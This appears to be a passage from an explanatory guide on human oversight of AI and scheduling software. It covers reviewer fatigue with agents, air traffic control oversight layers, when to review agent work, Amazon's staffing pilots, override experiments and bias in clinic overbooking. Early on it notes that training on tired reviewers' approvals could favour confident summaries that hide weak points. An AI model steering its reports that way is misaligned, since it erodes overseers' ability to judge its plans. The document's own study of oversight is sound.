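Language-model agents may make reviewers worse at their work over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve, and that they produce long records of reasoning, tool use and changes of plan faster than anyone can follow. It also argues that people who no longer do the task themselves lose the skill they need to judge it.

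The decline could also reinforce itself. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve plans with a short, confident summary more readily than plans that list weak points, training on those approvals will favour the confident summaries, and later reviewers will have less information with which to judge a plan.

The paper argues a position using other people's studies and reports no new experiment. In one of those studies, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Planners in a dispatch office might take similar shortcuts, but nobody has yet followed planners for a year to measure how much skill they lose.

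Some of the proposed remedies cost little. A planner can write down a decision before seeing the agent's, which prevents the agent's answer from becoming the starting point, and can regularly do the work without help. The firm can also watch for warning signs in its records:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Difficult plans take no longer to review than easy ones.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

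Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to meet the measure. If a firm set a minimum review time, for example, some planners would soon leave the plan open on screen without reviewing it. Planted errors are harder to catch without checking the plan.

### Air traffic control as a model

Nobody can watch every plan and also study months of records, so the work has to be divided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) proposes three layers of oversight. People in the *real-time layer* deal with single outputs before they cause harm, those in the *systemic layer* look for patterns and repair the system, and those in the *compliance layer* make sure that everyone meets regulations and contracts. All of them follow the same four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

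Their air traffic example has software that forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. Suppose it recommends that one of two converging aircraft turn left. The controller responsible for that sector of airspace goes through the steps in real time:

1. **Monitor.** The controller compares the warning with the radar, with the strips that record each flight's details, and with alerts from ground staff.
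2. **Assess the risk.** The controller considers whether the turn fits local airspace and what pilots normally do, how reliable the software has been lately, and how heavy the workload is at that moment.
3. **Decide.** The controller can accept the turn, adjust it, replace it with another instruction, or ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it. If the risk is high, the controller can switch off that function for some situations and work by hand, or call technical support.
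4. **Intervene.** The controller instructs the pilot, and the control system logs every action and conversation.

Engineers and experienced controllers in the systemic layer review the same event later, along with thousands of others. They monitor accuracy, error patterns and response times in weekly or monthly reviews, and act immediately after a safety incident. To find out why the software predicted a wrong path, they check the wind estimate and aircraft data it used, which the software must have saved. They may then decide to retrain the model or redesign a screen. Changed software often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

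Compliance officers monitor audits and incident reports, assess them against aviation rules, and can demand more evidence, order corrections or suspend a system.

The organisation measures success mainly by the number and severity of safety incidents, and secondarily by late arrivals. It also logs software errors that led to no incident. A delivery firm should do the same, because otherwise its records will leave out every bad decision that happened to turn out well.

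Gaube and colleagues also list three conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. These conditions help explain why someone missed an error. For example, if a planner overlooked a double-booked van because the screen showed only one route at a time, more training would not have helped.

The example is a filled-in template, and nobody has tested whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents. Controllers have an advantage over most dispatchers, since each handles one sector's traffic and works with the software's predictions continuously. One dispatcher with 500 routes can't do that, so a parcel company must rely much more on the systemic layer. The company should also name the person who must respond to each alarm. Even in air traffic control, the researchers list unclear responsibility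 between controllers and their supervisors as a way oversight can fail.

### Checking a calculation and checking a learned recommendation

The right kind of check also depends on how the system produces its output. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) compares two imaginary military systems. One calculates fuel-efficient flight routes from aircraft data, airspace restrictions and weather. A reviewer can check its fuel, weight and weather figures, and running it again gives the same route. The other is a learned model that recommends targets by combining images, radar and intelligence reports. Its supervisor has to weigh probabilities, recognise conditions the model can't handle, and have the power to overrule it. The comparison is an analysis of purchasing rules by a single coder and involved no real reviewers, but the distinction also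 applies to civilian scheduling.

The repair firm may have both kinds of output in one plan. The planner can check Paul's arrival time at D by recomputing it, but can't do the same for a learned model's forecast that the repair at D will take 50 minutes. A repair that lasts 80 minutes doesn't prove the forecast wrong either, since some repairs will always take longer than forecast.

The planner can judge such forecasts only across many jobs. Suppose the model gives a range for each job that should contain the actual duration 90% of the time. Of 200 finished jobs, about 180 should fall inside their ranges. If only 160 do, that is more than four standard errors below the expected count, and the ranges are too narrow. The planner should then repeat the count for each type of job.

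A learned model can also get worse even if nobody changes it, when new equipment or customers make its training data out of date. This is called *drift*. Lugo and Davis found that American defence guidance calls for monitoring after purchase but sets no threshold for detecting drift or for retraining. A firm should choose a threshold in advance. With 200 jobs, three standard errors below 90% is about 84%, so the firm could investigate, and if necessary retrain the model, whenever the share falls below that.

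### When to hold a limited number of reviews

Suppose an agent writes next month's rota for ten depots, one after another, and a manager has time to stop it and correct it three times. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, work out when the manager should do so. Their model makes three main assumptions:

- The agent's work strays further from what the manager wants with each depot it completes after a review.
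- A review reduces the error in the depots written since the last review to a fixed fraction, κ.
- Later reviews take more effort, because the manager has to read a longer draft.

The best schedule has the smallest sum of remaining error and reading effort. In a simple version, the first depot after a review has an error of 1, the second an error of 2, and so on, and each review halves the errors (κ = 0.5). The best schedule then depends on the effort of reading one depot's rota, measured in the same units as the errors.

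| Effort per depot read | Best times for the three reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 | After depots 3, 6 and 9 |
| 1 | After depots 1, 3 and 7 |
| 7 | After depots 1, 2 and 3 |

At an effort of 1, reviews after depots 1, 3 and 7 give a lower total than reviews after depots 3, 6 and 9 (24 rather than 28). They leave a larger error, 13 rather than 10, but reading adds only 11 to the total rather than 18.

Luo and Ding prove that, under their assumptions, the gaps before successive reviews never shrink in the best schedule. If reviewing takes no effort, the gaps differ by at most one step. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews belong at the beginning. The proof doesn't restrict how much work follows the last review.

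Two further tests had ten steps and three reviews. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers in one test and built ten web pages in the other. Language models stood in for the human reviewer and scored the results out of 10.

| Reviews after steps | Score, papers | Length of text read, papers | Score, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
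| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | **7.74** |
| 1, 4, 9 | **5.06** | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Any three reviews were better than none. For the papers, the quality scores lie within about one standard error of one another, so timing made little difference to quality, but late reviews required over three times as much reading as the earliest ones. For the web pages, late reviews also gave worse results than reviews spread through the work. The tests can't show that growing gaps are better than even ones, because the nearly even schedule of 2, 5 and 8 also fits the rule, and only the schedule of 7, 8 and 9 doesn't.

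The result applies to a rota or timetable that an agent builds piece by piece. It doesn't justify scheduling most reviews of separate daily plans early in the month, because Friday's routes take no longer to read than Monday's. When every review takes the same time, nearly even gaps are again best in the model. The model also has errors growing in the same way after every review, which is unlikely to hold after a software update or a move to a new city. A firm should therefore keep some reviews in reserve for those weeks instead of fixing every date in advance.

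## When human overrides help and when they harm

Reviewing plans is worth the time only if the resulting changes improve them. An override can reflect information the system lacks, such as a customer's absence, but it can also reflect habit, haste or one team's interest at the expense of another's. The reason often isn't clear from the change itself.

Suppose the repair firm's system sends Paul to D and then to C, and he reverses the order. If the customer at D is out until 10:15, the change helps, because Paul finishes his second job at 11:30 instead of waiting outside for 45 minutes and finishing at 12:30. If the customer is at home, the change saves Paul 15 minutes of driving but makes the customer wait half an hour, which is a bad exchange at the manager's weight of 1. The log entry is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the override helped.

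### What blocking gains and loses

Suppose a firm's planners make 100 overrides in a month. Thirty gain the firm $10 each, and the other seventy cost it $5 each.

| Policy | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every override | $300 | $350 | −$50 |
| Block every override | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Block half of all overrides at random | $150 | $175 | −$25 |
| Block half of the harmful ones | $300 | $175 | +$125 |
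| Block half of the harmful ones and ten helpful ones | $200 | $175 | +$25 |

Banning all overrides would save $50, because it would prevent $350 of harm but lose $300 of benefit from useful knowledge. A manager who saw only the first two rows would choose the ban, but even a mediocre filter does better. For example, a filter that stops 35 harmful overrides saves more than a ban if it stops no more than 12 helpful ones.

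The same figures give a rule for a single override. If *p* is the chance that it helps, the firm should allow it when 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. A planner who is wrong more often than right can still be worth following, because the gain from a success is larger than the loss from a mistake. If a mistake cost $50 instead of $5, *p* would have to be above five sixths.

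### Amazon's staffing pilots

Amazon is testing software that recommends how many people should work at each point in a warehouse and when to move them. Business Insider described the pilots in June and July 2026, using internal documents and messages. One system, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who could move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of the June report. The pilot focuses on loading parcels into outbound carts.

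Internal documents put the possible saving at nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon says these figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models. They work out at about $28 an hour, so they probably include only labour costs, not effects such as parcels missing their lorry.

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the July report, says that some warehouse managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automation or found ways around it. Many of their complaints were specific enough to check.

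| Managers' complaint | Likely fault, if true | How Amazon could check |
|---|---|---|
| The software cuts staff after a brief dip in parcels | Forecasts that overreact | Compare each forecast with the parcels that arrived in the next hour |
| It takes people away from urgent work | Too little weight on deadlines | Count late parcels after each move |
| Workers can't take new tasks while the systems synchronise | A technical fault | Measure the idle minutes |
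| Parcels circle the building instead of being dealt with the first time | A cost missing from the objective | Count second passes |
| It ignores differences in what workers can do | Missing data | Compare forecast and actual output for each team |

To illustrate the last complaint, one manager contrasted a tall, heavy man with a small woman of 67 and asked whether the algorithm took into account which of them was better at clearing a backlog. The manager may have known how the two colleagues worked, or may have been guessing from their age and build.

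Other overrides served local interests. Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect those areas' productivity, although the whole warehouse bears the cost of spare workers. Amazon also acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses had more staff than they needed, and that people hid working hours by editing time records.

Amazon concluded in internal documents that good software recommendations were necessary but not enough. It planned to track manual changes more closely and then limit how far managers could depart from the software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that roadmaps listed "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager demanded that it stop immediately, and a product manager suspended it within minutes.

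Amazon replied that the central premise of the July report was wrong. It said it was testing the software in a small number of American warehouses, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software only gave them better information. The company also said that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document, and that the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for criticism of the pilot.

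That last point is fair. A channel for reporting problems will contain mostly problems, so nobody can estimate from these messages how often the software was wrong. But the statement that managers decide describes the current pilot, while the roadmap describes what Amazon planned next, so the two don't contradict each other. The quick suspension also suggests that managers had real influence at that stage.

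Amazon's measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual changes to staffing. That is a poor target, because a manager's correction of a bad forecast counts as a failure. Amazon could meet it by improving the software or by blocking manual changes. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* suggests that a lack of guardrails may have hurt the project, but leaves open whether the system will work better with less human intervention.

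### Measuring accuracy without enforcing everything

An Amazon document, according to IT之家, argued that the company couldn't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is wrong for forecasts, because the company can compare the predicted number of parcels with the number that arrived, whatever managers did with their staff.

When a manager rejects a recommendation from scheduling software, nobody sees what it would have achieved. Comparing accepted recommendations with rejected ones doesn't solve the problem, because managers tend to override in unusual conditions. Suppose a station handles 1,000 parcels an hour in calm periods, when the manager accepts the software's staffing, and 800 in hectic periods, when the manager overrides it. The overrides seem to reduce output by 200 parcels an hour. But if the station would have handled only 700 in those hours with the software's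 staffing, the overrides raised output by 100.

Enforcing every recommendation would leave Amazon with the opposite gap, since it would no longer see what the managers' choices would have achieved. The solution is to let chance decide when overrides take effect, which is *randomised compliance*. In a warehouse it could work like this:

1. The software records its own recommendation and the manager's preferred staffing before anyone moves.
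2. Before each shift, a random draw decides whether the managers' overrides will count. Changes for safety or legal reasons always count.
3. Amazon records parcels handled, late parcels and paid hours for the whole building, because a worker who stays in one area is missing from another.
4. After several weeks, analysts compare the two groups of shifts. Since chance formed the groups, hectic shifts should be about equally common in both, and the difference in results estimates what the overrides are worth.

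Drawing lots for each request would be simpler but would work badly here. A manager who lost one draw could ask again three minutes later, and each move changes the staffing of the next station.

The trial needn't take long. Suppose output per shift typically varies by 10%, and Amazon wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2%. The usual formula, with the conventional 5% limit for false alarms, gives

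2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 2)² ≈ 392 shifts in each group.

Ten warehouses running two shifts a day would complete these 784 shifts in about six weeks. Shifts in the same building resemble one another, so a careful firm would allow more time.

If managers can get enforcement suspended, analysts would distort the results by dropping those shifts, because the remaining enforced shifts would be the ones where the software did well. Analysts should therefore compare shifts by their original random assignment, including those in which somebody intervened. They also need honest time records, which is another reason to worry about hidden hours.

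Amazon's argument therefore supports enforcing recommendations on some randomly chosen shifts for a limited period. It doesn't support enforcing them everywhere.

### Drivers who leave the computed order

Delivery data show how often people depart from an efficient route, but they show less about whether the departures do harm. In the largest study of such data, *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) used records of more than 1.4 million parcel deliveries by 1,733 couriers in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict speeds between addresses, then computed the fastest order of stops for each route and recomputed it after every delivery. Routes of 20 or more stops took too long to solve exactly, so the final analysis covered 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops.

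Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. The share was 65% when they had two parcels left and below 30% when they had 14 or more. They favoured nearby stops, even when a longer trip now would have saved time later. By the model's predictions, the median route took 54% longer than the computed one, and only 6.2% of routes were at least as fast.

These figures don't measure how much time overrides add. The researchers computed the benchmark afterwards and didn't know which navigation tools the couriers had, so the couriers may never have seen it. Nobody drove the computed routes either. An optimiser searching for the lowest predicted time will favour trips whose time the model has underestimated, which makes its best route look faster than it would be. The couriers' own routes took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted, so it did underestimate times in general.

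The study includes a useful test of one kind of private information, knowledge of traffic. If couriers left the computed order to avoid traffic jams, the routes with the longest predicted times should have finished sooner than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul did not find this. Their result counts against the idea that couriers knew more about traffic, but couriers may still have known when a customer was at home or when an office accepted parcels.

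Experience made little difference to the median excess, which was 54% for couriers with more than 11 days of previous work in the data and 55% for the others. The gap between the averages was larger, at 83% and 125%, so experienced couriers differed mainly in taking fewer very bad routes.

A second study, *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018), examined a year of soft-drink deliveries in the United States and Mexico on routes the company had planned in advance. Crews deviated from the planned order of stops on 75.1% of 55,525 routes. This figure counts whole routes, although it is sometimes quoted as three quarters of deliveries. To isolate the effect of changing the order, the researchers measured straight-line distances between stops.

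| | United States | Mexico | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 47,881 | 7,644 | 55,525 |
| Routes that left the planned order | 79.8% | 45.8% | 75.1% |
| Extra straight-line distance on those routes | 1.7% | 12.1% | 2.6% |

Li and Phillips conclude that the departures added no economic value, but their evidence for the United States doesn't establish this. The average American route was 107 kilometres long, so a 1.7% increase is less than two kilometres if driving distance rises in proportion. Completing a delivery on the first visit may well be worth that much extra driving, and a measure of distance would miss the benefit. In Mexico, the same calculation gives almost nine extra kilometres on a 73-kilometre route, which is harder to justify.

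Both studies found more departures on routes with more stops, and Li and Phillips also found that these departures added proportionally more distance. Those routes are therefore a sensible place to start looking for harmful overrides. But the excess, 54% in one study and 2.6% in the other, mostly reflects what the researchers compared the drivers with. To learn whether overrides help, a firm has to stop some of them and compare the results.

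### Experiments that blocked overrides

Retailers have run such experiments on stock and prices, where managers also change software's decisions or recommendations. One motive is that managers' changes often look like habit. For example, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 talk on a field experiment in retail, finds that store managers postpone orders the system recommends and rush to place orders it doesn't.

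Software at an American car-parts retailer flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, but the company's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, professors Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha had the company follow the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

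On products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall loss arose because most car parts are mature or in decline. New products have no sales history for software to learn from, but buyers hear from manufacturers which parts dealers are ordering. The retailer could keep most of the benefit with a rule that allows overrides only on new products. Scheduling software similarly has little history for a building that opened last month or a technician who started last week. The managers in Peru, who probably assigned cases better than an algorithm did, also had many new staff.

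The fashion retailer Zalando tested a finer filter. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it with a larger discount that must be the same in every country. This rule saves managers work but ignores differences between markets. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised experiments. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. They first ranked the overrides by comparing the company's forecast profit margins at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first experiment used only the lower half of this ranking. Managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't change their behaviour in response. The second covered the whole range of products and blocked every override in the treated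 group.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | Those with poor predicted results | All |
| Effect on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | Negative, but not statistically significant |

The second column gives effects on products that managers had tried to override. The researchers split these products at the middle of the ranking. Blocking overrides in the better half reduced profit. Blocking them in the worse half seemed to raise it, but that estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Zalando's results resemble the $10 and $5 example, in which a selective filter does better than banning all overrides or allowing them all.

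There are two reasons to be cautious about the 237% figure. These products earned little to begin with, and half of the sample would have lost money under the managers' prices, so even a modest gain is a large percentage. Two weeks is also a short trial for seasonal clothes. A coat that doesn't sell at a moderate discount in November may need a bigger one in January, and the experiment would include the money saved in November without the later cost.

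The company's own forecasts could identify good overrides, even though the algorithm hadn't chosen those prices. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had to obey safety limits, such as a maximum change in price from one week to the next, while managers could break them. Part of the managers' value therefore came from knowing when a limit was too tight. A firm that finds this pattern should review the limit.

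A manager who overrides a routing decision to keep a worker leaves another area short, whereas a manager who changes the price of a boot takes nothing directly from a colleague. Firms that schedule people should therefore expect more overrides that help one team but harm the whole operation, and should measure results across all the teams involved.

### Changing the advice instead

A firm can also reduce overrides by giving people recommendations they are more likely to follow. At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages. In slides on the study, Imdahl reports that about three quarters of these switches were to a larger box, and that they increased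 packing time by about half.

The researchers distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the software's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something the software doesn't and has a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly, for example because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement. Banning larger boxes would be a poor response to either, because the first packer would have to use a worse solution and the second would still have trouble making the items fit.

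The team trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages beforehand. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. In another summary of the trial, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that it covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks. Among the targeted packages, switches to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

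The time saved matters more than the drop in switches, because any firm can reduce overrides by recommending whatever people would have done anyway. The method may also waste cardboard and van space. Under the old algorithm, packers didn't switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so the new instructions may call for larger boxes that packers don't need.

Routing software could use the same idea. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest adding a penalty for long stretches between stops, since couriers tend to refuse them. A route planned to take 2% longer may be faster in practice if the courier follows it to the end. They also suggest showing couriers only two or three good choices for the next stop, so that couriers keep some control but can't make a disastrous choice. This is untested and could hide useful options. For example, a courier who knows that a customer leaves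 at noon can't act on it if that customer isn't on the screen.

### Rules for accepting an override

An override rule should make it easy to use private information and harder to act on habit. A simple first step is to ask for a reason. The reason should name a fact that someone can check later, and it should take only a few seconds to give, or people will pick the first option on the list.

| Paul's reason for going to C first | What the firm can do |
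|---|---|
| "The customer at D is out until 10:15" | Accept it, and ask the customer about future visits |
| "The repair at D will take two hours" | Accept it, and compare the estimate with the job report |
| "The road to D is icy" | Accept it at once, and warn the other technician |
| "I always start at C" | Keep the plan, unless Paul can say why he does |

The reason a manager gives for an override can be an excuse. A warehouse manager who wants spare staff, for example, can always write that more parcels are coming. The firm can check such claims against what happened. Suppose a manager gives this reason 40 times, and the number of parcels rises in 14 of those cases. If it rises in a third of all hours anyway, a guess would have been right about 13 times. The firm should then stop accepting that reason from that manager without further evidence, but continue to accept other reasons.

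The system can also calculate how an override would change the cost under its own objective, much as Zalando's filter did. For Paul's reversal, it would calculate a cost of 80 instead of 65.

| Result of the calculation | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The override scores better than the plan | The search missed it, or a limit is too tight | Accept it and investigate |
| It scores slightly worse | A mistake would cost little | Accept it with a reason |
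| It scores much worse | Either the data are badly wrong or the override is | Ask for a checkable reason or a second opinion |
| It breaks a legal rule | The planner may not know the rule | Refuse it and explain |

The score alone can't determine whether an override should go ahead, because it leaves out information that the planner has and the system lacks. On the morning when D's customer is out, Paul's reversal still scores 15 worse, although it saves him an hour. A filter that relied only on the score would tend to block the overrides that correct the largest errors in the data. Combining the score with a reason avoids this, because an override that scores much worse can still go ahead, but only if the planner gives a specific, checkable reason.

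Some overrides should bypass the filter. A driver must be able to refuse an unsafe road without waiting for a calculation or winning a random draw. Refusing to do something dangerous also differs from demanding a different plan, because the usual harm from an unnecessary refusal is a delay.

A filter also needs regular testing. Once the firm blocks an override, it no longer learns how that override would have turned out, so a filter that was right last year can go wrong unnoticed. The firm can let through a random tenth of the blocked overrides, apart from illegal ones. If it blocks 200 a month, it will have about 120 results after six months, enough to notice if many of them were good. The repair firm makes too few decisions for this, so its manager can instead discuss each week's overrides with Paul and Ines and write down what they learned.

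Good overrides that recur belong in the system. If Paul reverses the order of his jobs on three Tuesdays because the customer at D takes a child to school, the planner should record that D is free only after 10:15 on Tuesdays. Paul, or anyone covering for him, then gets the right route without having to intervene. A one-off event, such as a funeral that closes a street for the morning, shouldn't change any permanent rule. Before a repeated change is made automatic, somebody should ask why people keep making it, as with the rules that software learns from past routes.

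Firms can also use people's judgment as data. Huelden and colleagues cite an experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer in which software imitated salespeople's past pricing, and its recommendations raised profit. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a field experiment by Kawaguchi with workers who stock vending machines. The workers did no worse when they ignored the algorithm's advice, and they followed it more often once the algorithm took their beliefs into account. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answer even slightly.

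Strict enforcement can therefore harm a firm more than the overrides it blocks would. People who can't change a plan openly have less reason to explain what is wrong with it, and some will change it secretly, as Amazon's hidden hours suggest. The firm then loses both the overrides and the reasons for them, so it has less information for improving the next plan.

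## Finding and correcting bias in schedules and routes

Planners can't override bias they don't notice, and bias is hard to notice in a single plan. Each plan may look reasonable while the same group keeps getting the worst places. This can happen even when the planning system's forecasts are accurate and its objective counts everyone's time equally, as happens at clinics that overbook.

### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

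Missed appointments leave doctors idle, so some clinics give two patients the same slot, expecting one of them not to come. The scheduling software uses a learned model to predict each patient's chance of attending. An optimiser then arranges the patients to minimise a weighted sum of their waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime.

Suppose a clinic books two patients into the same slot, and each has a 30% chance of missing the appointment. Both will come 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and one will then have to wait. If each had a 10% chance of missing it, both would come 81% of the time. The optimiser therefore tends to pair patients who are more likely to miss appointments and give the others their own slots.

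Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe a morning with five patients and four half-hour slots. With the risks above, the average waits would be:

| Slot | Patients | Chance that each comes | Average wait of a patient who comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | One | 90% | None |
| 9:30 | Two | 70% | 10.5 minutes |
| 10:00 | One | 70% | 14.7 minutes |
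| 10:30 | One | 90% | 10.3 minutes |

The patient at 10:00 has a slot to herself but waits longest on average, because she is delayed whenever both patients before her turn up. The three higher-risk patients wait 11.9 minutes on average, and the other two wait 5.1. This gap arises even though every forecast is correct and the objective weights all patients' waiting time equally. Patients who miss their appointments don't wait, so the extra waiting falls entirely on people who kept theirs.

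If a scheduling system gives worse slots to patients it predicts will miss appointments, a racial group that misses more appointments will get more of those slots. Black patients in the United States do miss more on average, for reasons that include low income and unreliable transport. The effect may also reinforce itself, because a patient who has waited an hour may skip the next visit, which raises her predicted risk and gets her another bad slot.

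### The 30% gap and four ways to close it

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. They used data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher risk of missing appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*.

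Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, compare four ways to correct the bias. The last column shows how much worse each schedule was than the standard one on waiting, idle time and overtime combined.

| Repair | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | None | 14% |
| Forecast without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
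| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing sensitive data doesn't close the gap because other data carry much of the same information. The second repair left out postcode, marital status and employment status, but the model still used the number of appointments each patient had missed. If a patient missed two visits because the bus didn't come, that number reflects her transport problem even if her record doesn't include it. Deleting only race would achieve even less, because all of these other data would remain.

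The most successful repair changed the objective and kept the same forecasts. The standard objective adds up all patients' waiting time. The new one counts only the waits of whichever racial group is expected to wait longer, along with the doctor's idle time and overtime. Suppose Black patients would wait 13 minutes on average and others 10. Changes to waiting time then improve the score only if they reduce the 13, for example by swapping a Black patient in a doubled slot with a patient from the other group whose risk is almost the same. Once the 13 falls below the other group's average, the objective counts the other group's waits instead, so reducing Black patients' waits further no longer improves the score. The repair made schedules only slightly less efficient, probably because many such swaps are available between patients with similar risks.

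Shanklin and colleagues' figures show that the third repair, which ignores race, does little better than deleting the socio-economic data. This doesn't support their claim that it largely avoids the trade-off between fairness and efficiency. The original study concluded that methods which ignore race failed to deliver both fairness and efficiency. All these results come from computed schedules for one clinic's patients, so they don't show how patients would respond.

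### Is it fair to use race?

Some critics argue that including race in the objective brings back the discrimination that software was supposed to remove. Shanklin and colleagues reply that ignoring race preserves existing inequality, and the original study starts from the premise that it is unethical to punish Black patients for lower predicted attendance. People who reject that premise might still accept the narrower argument that a patient who turned up on time did nothing to deserve a longer wait, whatever others with similar records do.

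But the narrower argument applies equally to a white patient with no car, who may well end up in the doubled slot even if the schedule protects a group's average wait. A maximum wait for each individual would protect that patient. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) sets such limits in advance, and a clinic can adjust them to how long patients will tolerate waiting. On the five-patient morning, a 20-minute limit would rule out any doubled slot, because one of the two patients might wait 30 minutes. The clinic would then have more idle time or see fewer patients, and one group could still wait longer than another within the limit.

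Another option is a quota on good slots. If 30% of patients are Black, the optimiser could choose any schedule that gives them at least 20% of the desirable slots. A version that doesn't use race would reserve the same share for the third of patients with the highest predicted risk. Either rule is easy to explain, but somebody has to define a desirable slot, and a quota doesn't account for how bad the remaining slots are.

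The law also limits the choice. Shanklin and colleagues noted that the United States regulated the explicit use of race in hiring, lending and housing, but not in healthcare. An employer should therefore get legal advice before copying the clinic's objective into a shift schedule.

### Using the forecast to help patients attend

A clinic can avoid part of the dilemma by using the forecast differently. UCSF Health in San Francisco considered overbooking with a model from Epic, its health records software supplier. The model's inputs included ethnicity, religion and body mass index. *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021) reports that UCSF built a model without the sensitive inputs and found that it performed about as well. The new model still used past missed appointments, so UCSF decided against using it for booking and instead offered reminders and lifts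 to patients at high risk of missing appointments. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% in 12 departments, but there was no control group to show what caused the fall.

Trials with control groups have had mixed results. The table shows the share of high-risk patients who missed their appointments.

| Setting | Extra help | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, Cleveland, 2022 | Calls from schedulers | 36% | 33% |
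| MetroHealth, Black patients only | Calls from schedulers | 42% | 36% |
| Penn Medicine, Philadelphia, 2024 | Automated calls | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Hospital MRI department, 2023 | Calls from schedulers | 22.0% | 21.9% |

MetroHealth called a random selection of patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. Schedulers offered transport or a video appointment to patients who had difficulty coming, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023). Among Black patients assigned to get calls, 36% of appointments were missed. The rate without calls was 42%, according to Flagel's *Prediction without intervention* (2026), so the reduction was about 14%, not 36% as the university states. That is still larger than the reduction for patients overall, so the racial gap narrowed.

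Penn Medicine's trial was much bigger, with 59,994 patients. Its staff had first asked 186 patients why they missed a visit, and 22% said they hadn't known about it, the most common answer. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that calls raised completed appointments most among Black patients. Penn adopted the calls widely, and the improvement lasted through six months of follow-up.

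In the MRI study, *From prediction to practice*, the fair test of the phone calls is the comparison with the control group, which shows almost no difference. Patients who answered the phone missed 18.4% of their scans and those who didn't answer missed 26.7%, but this gap doesn't show that the calls worked, because people who answer their phones may be more likely to attend anyway.

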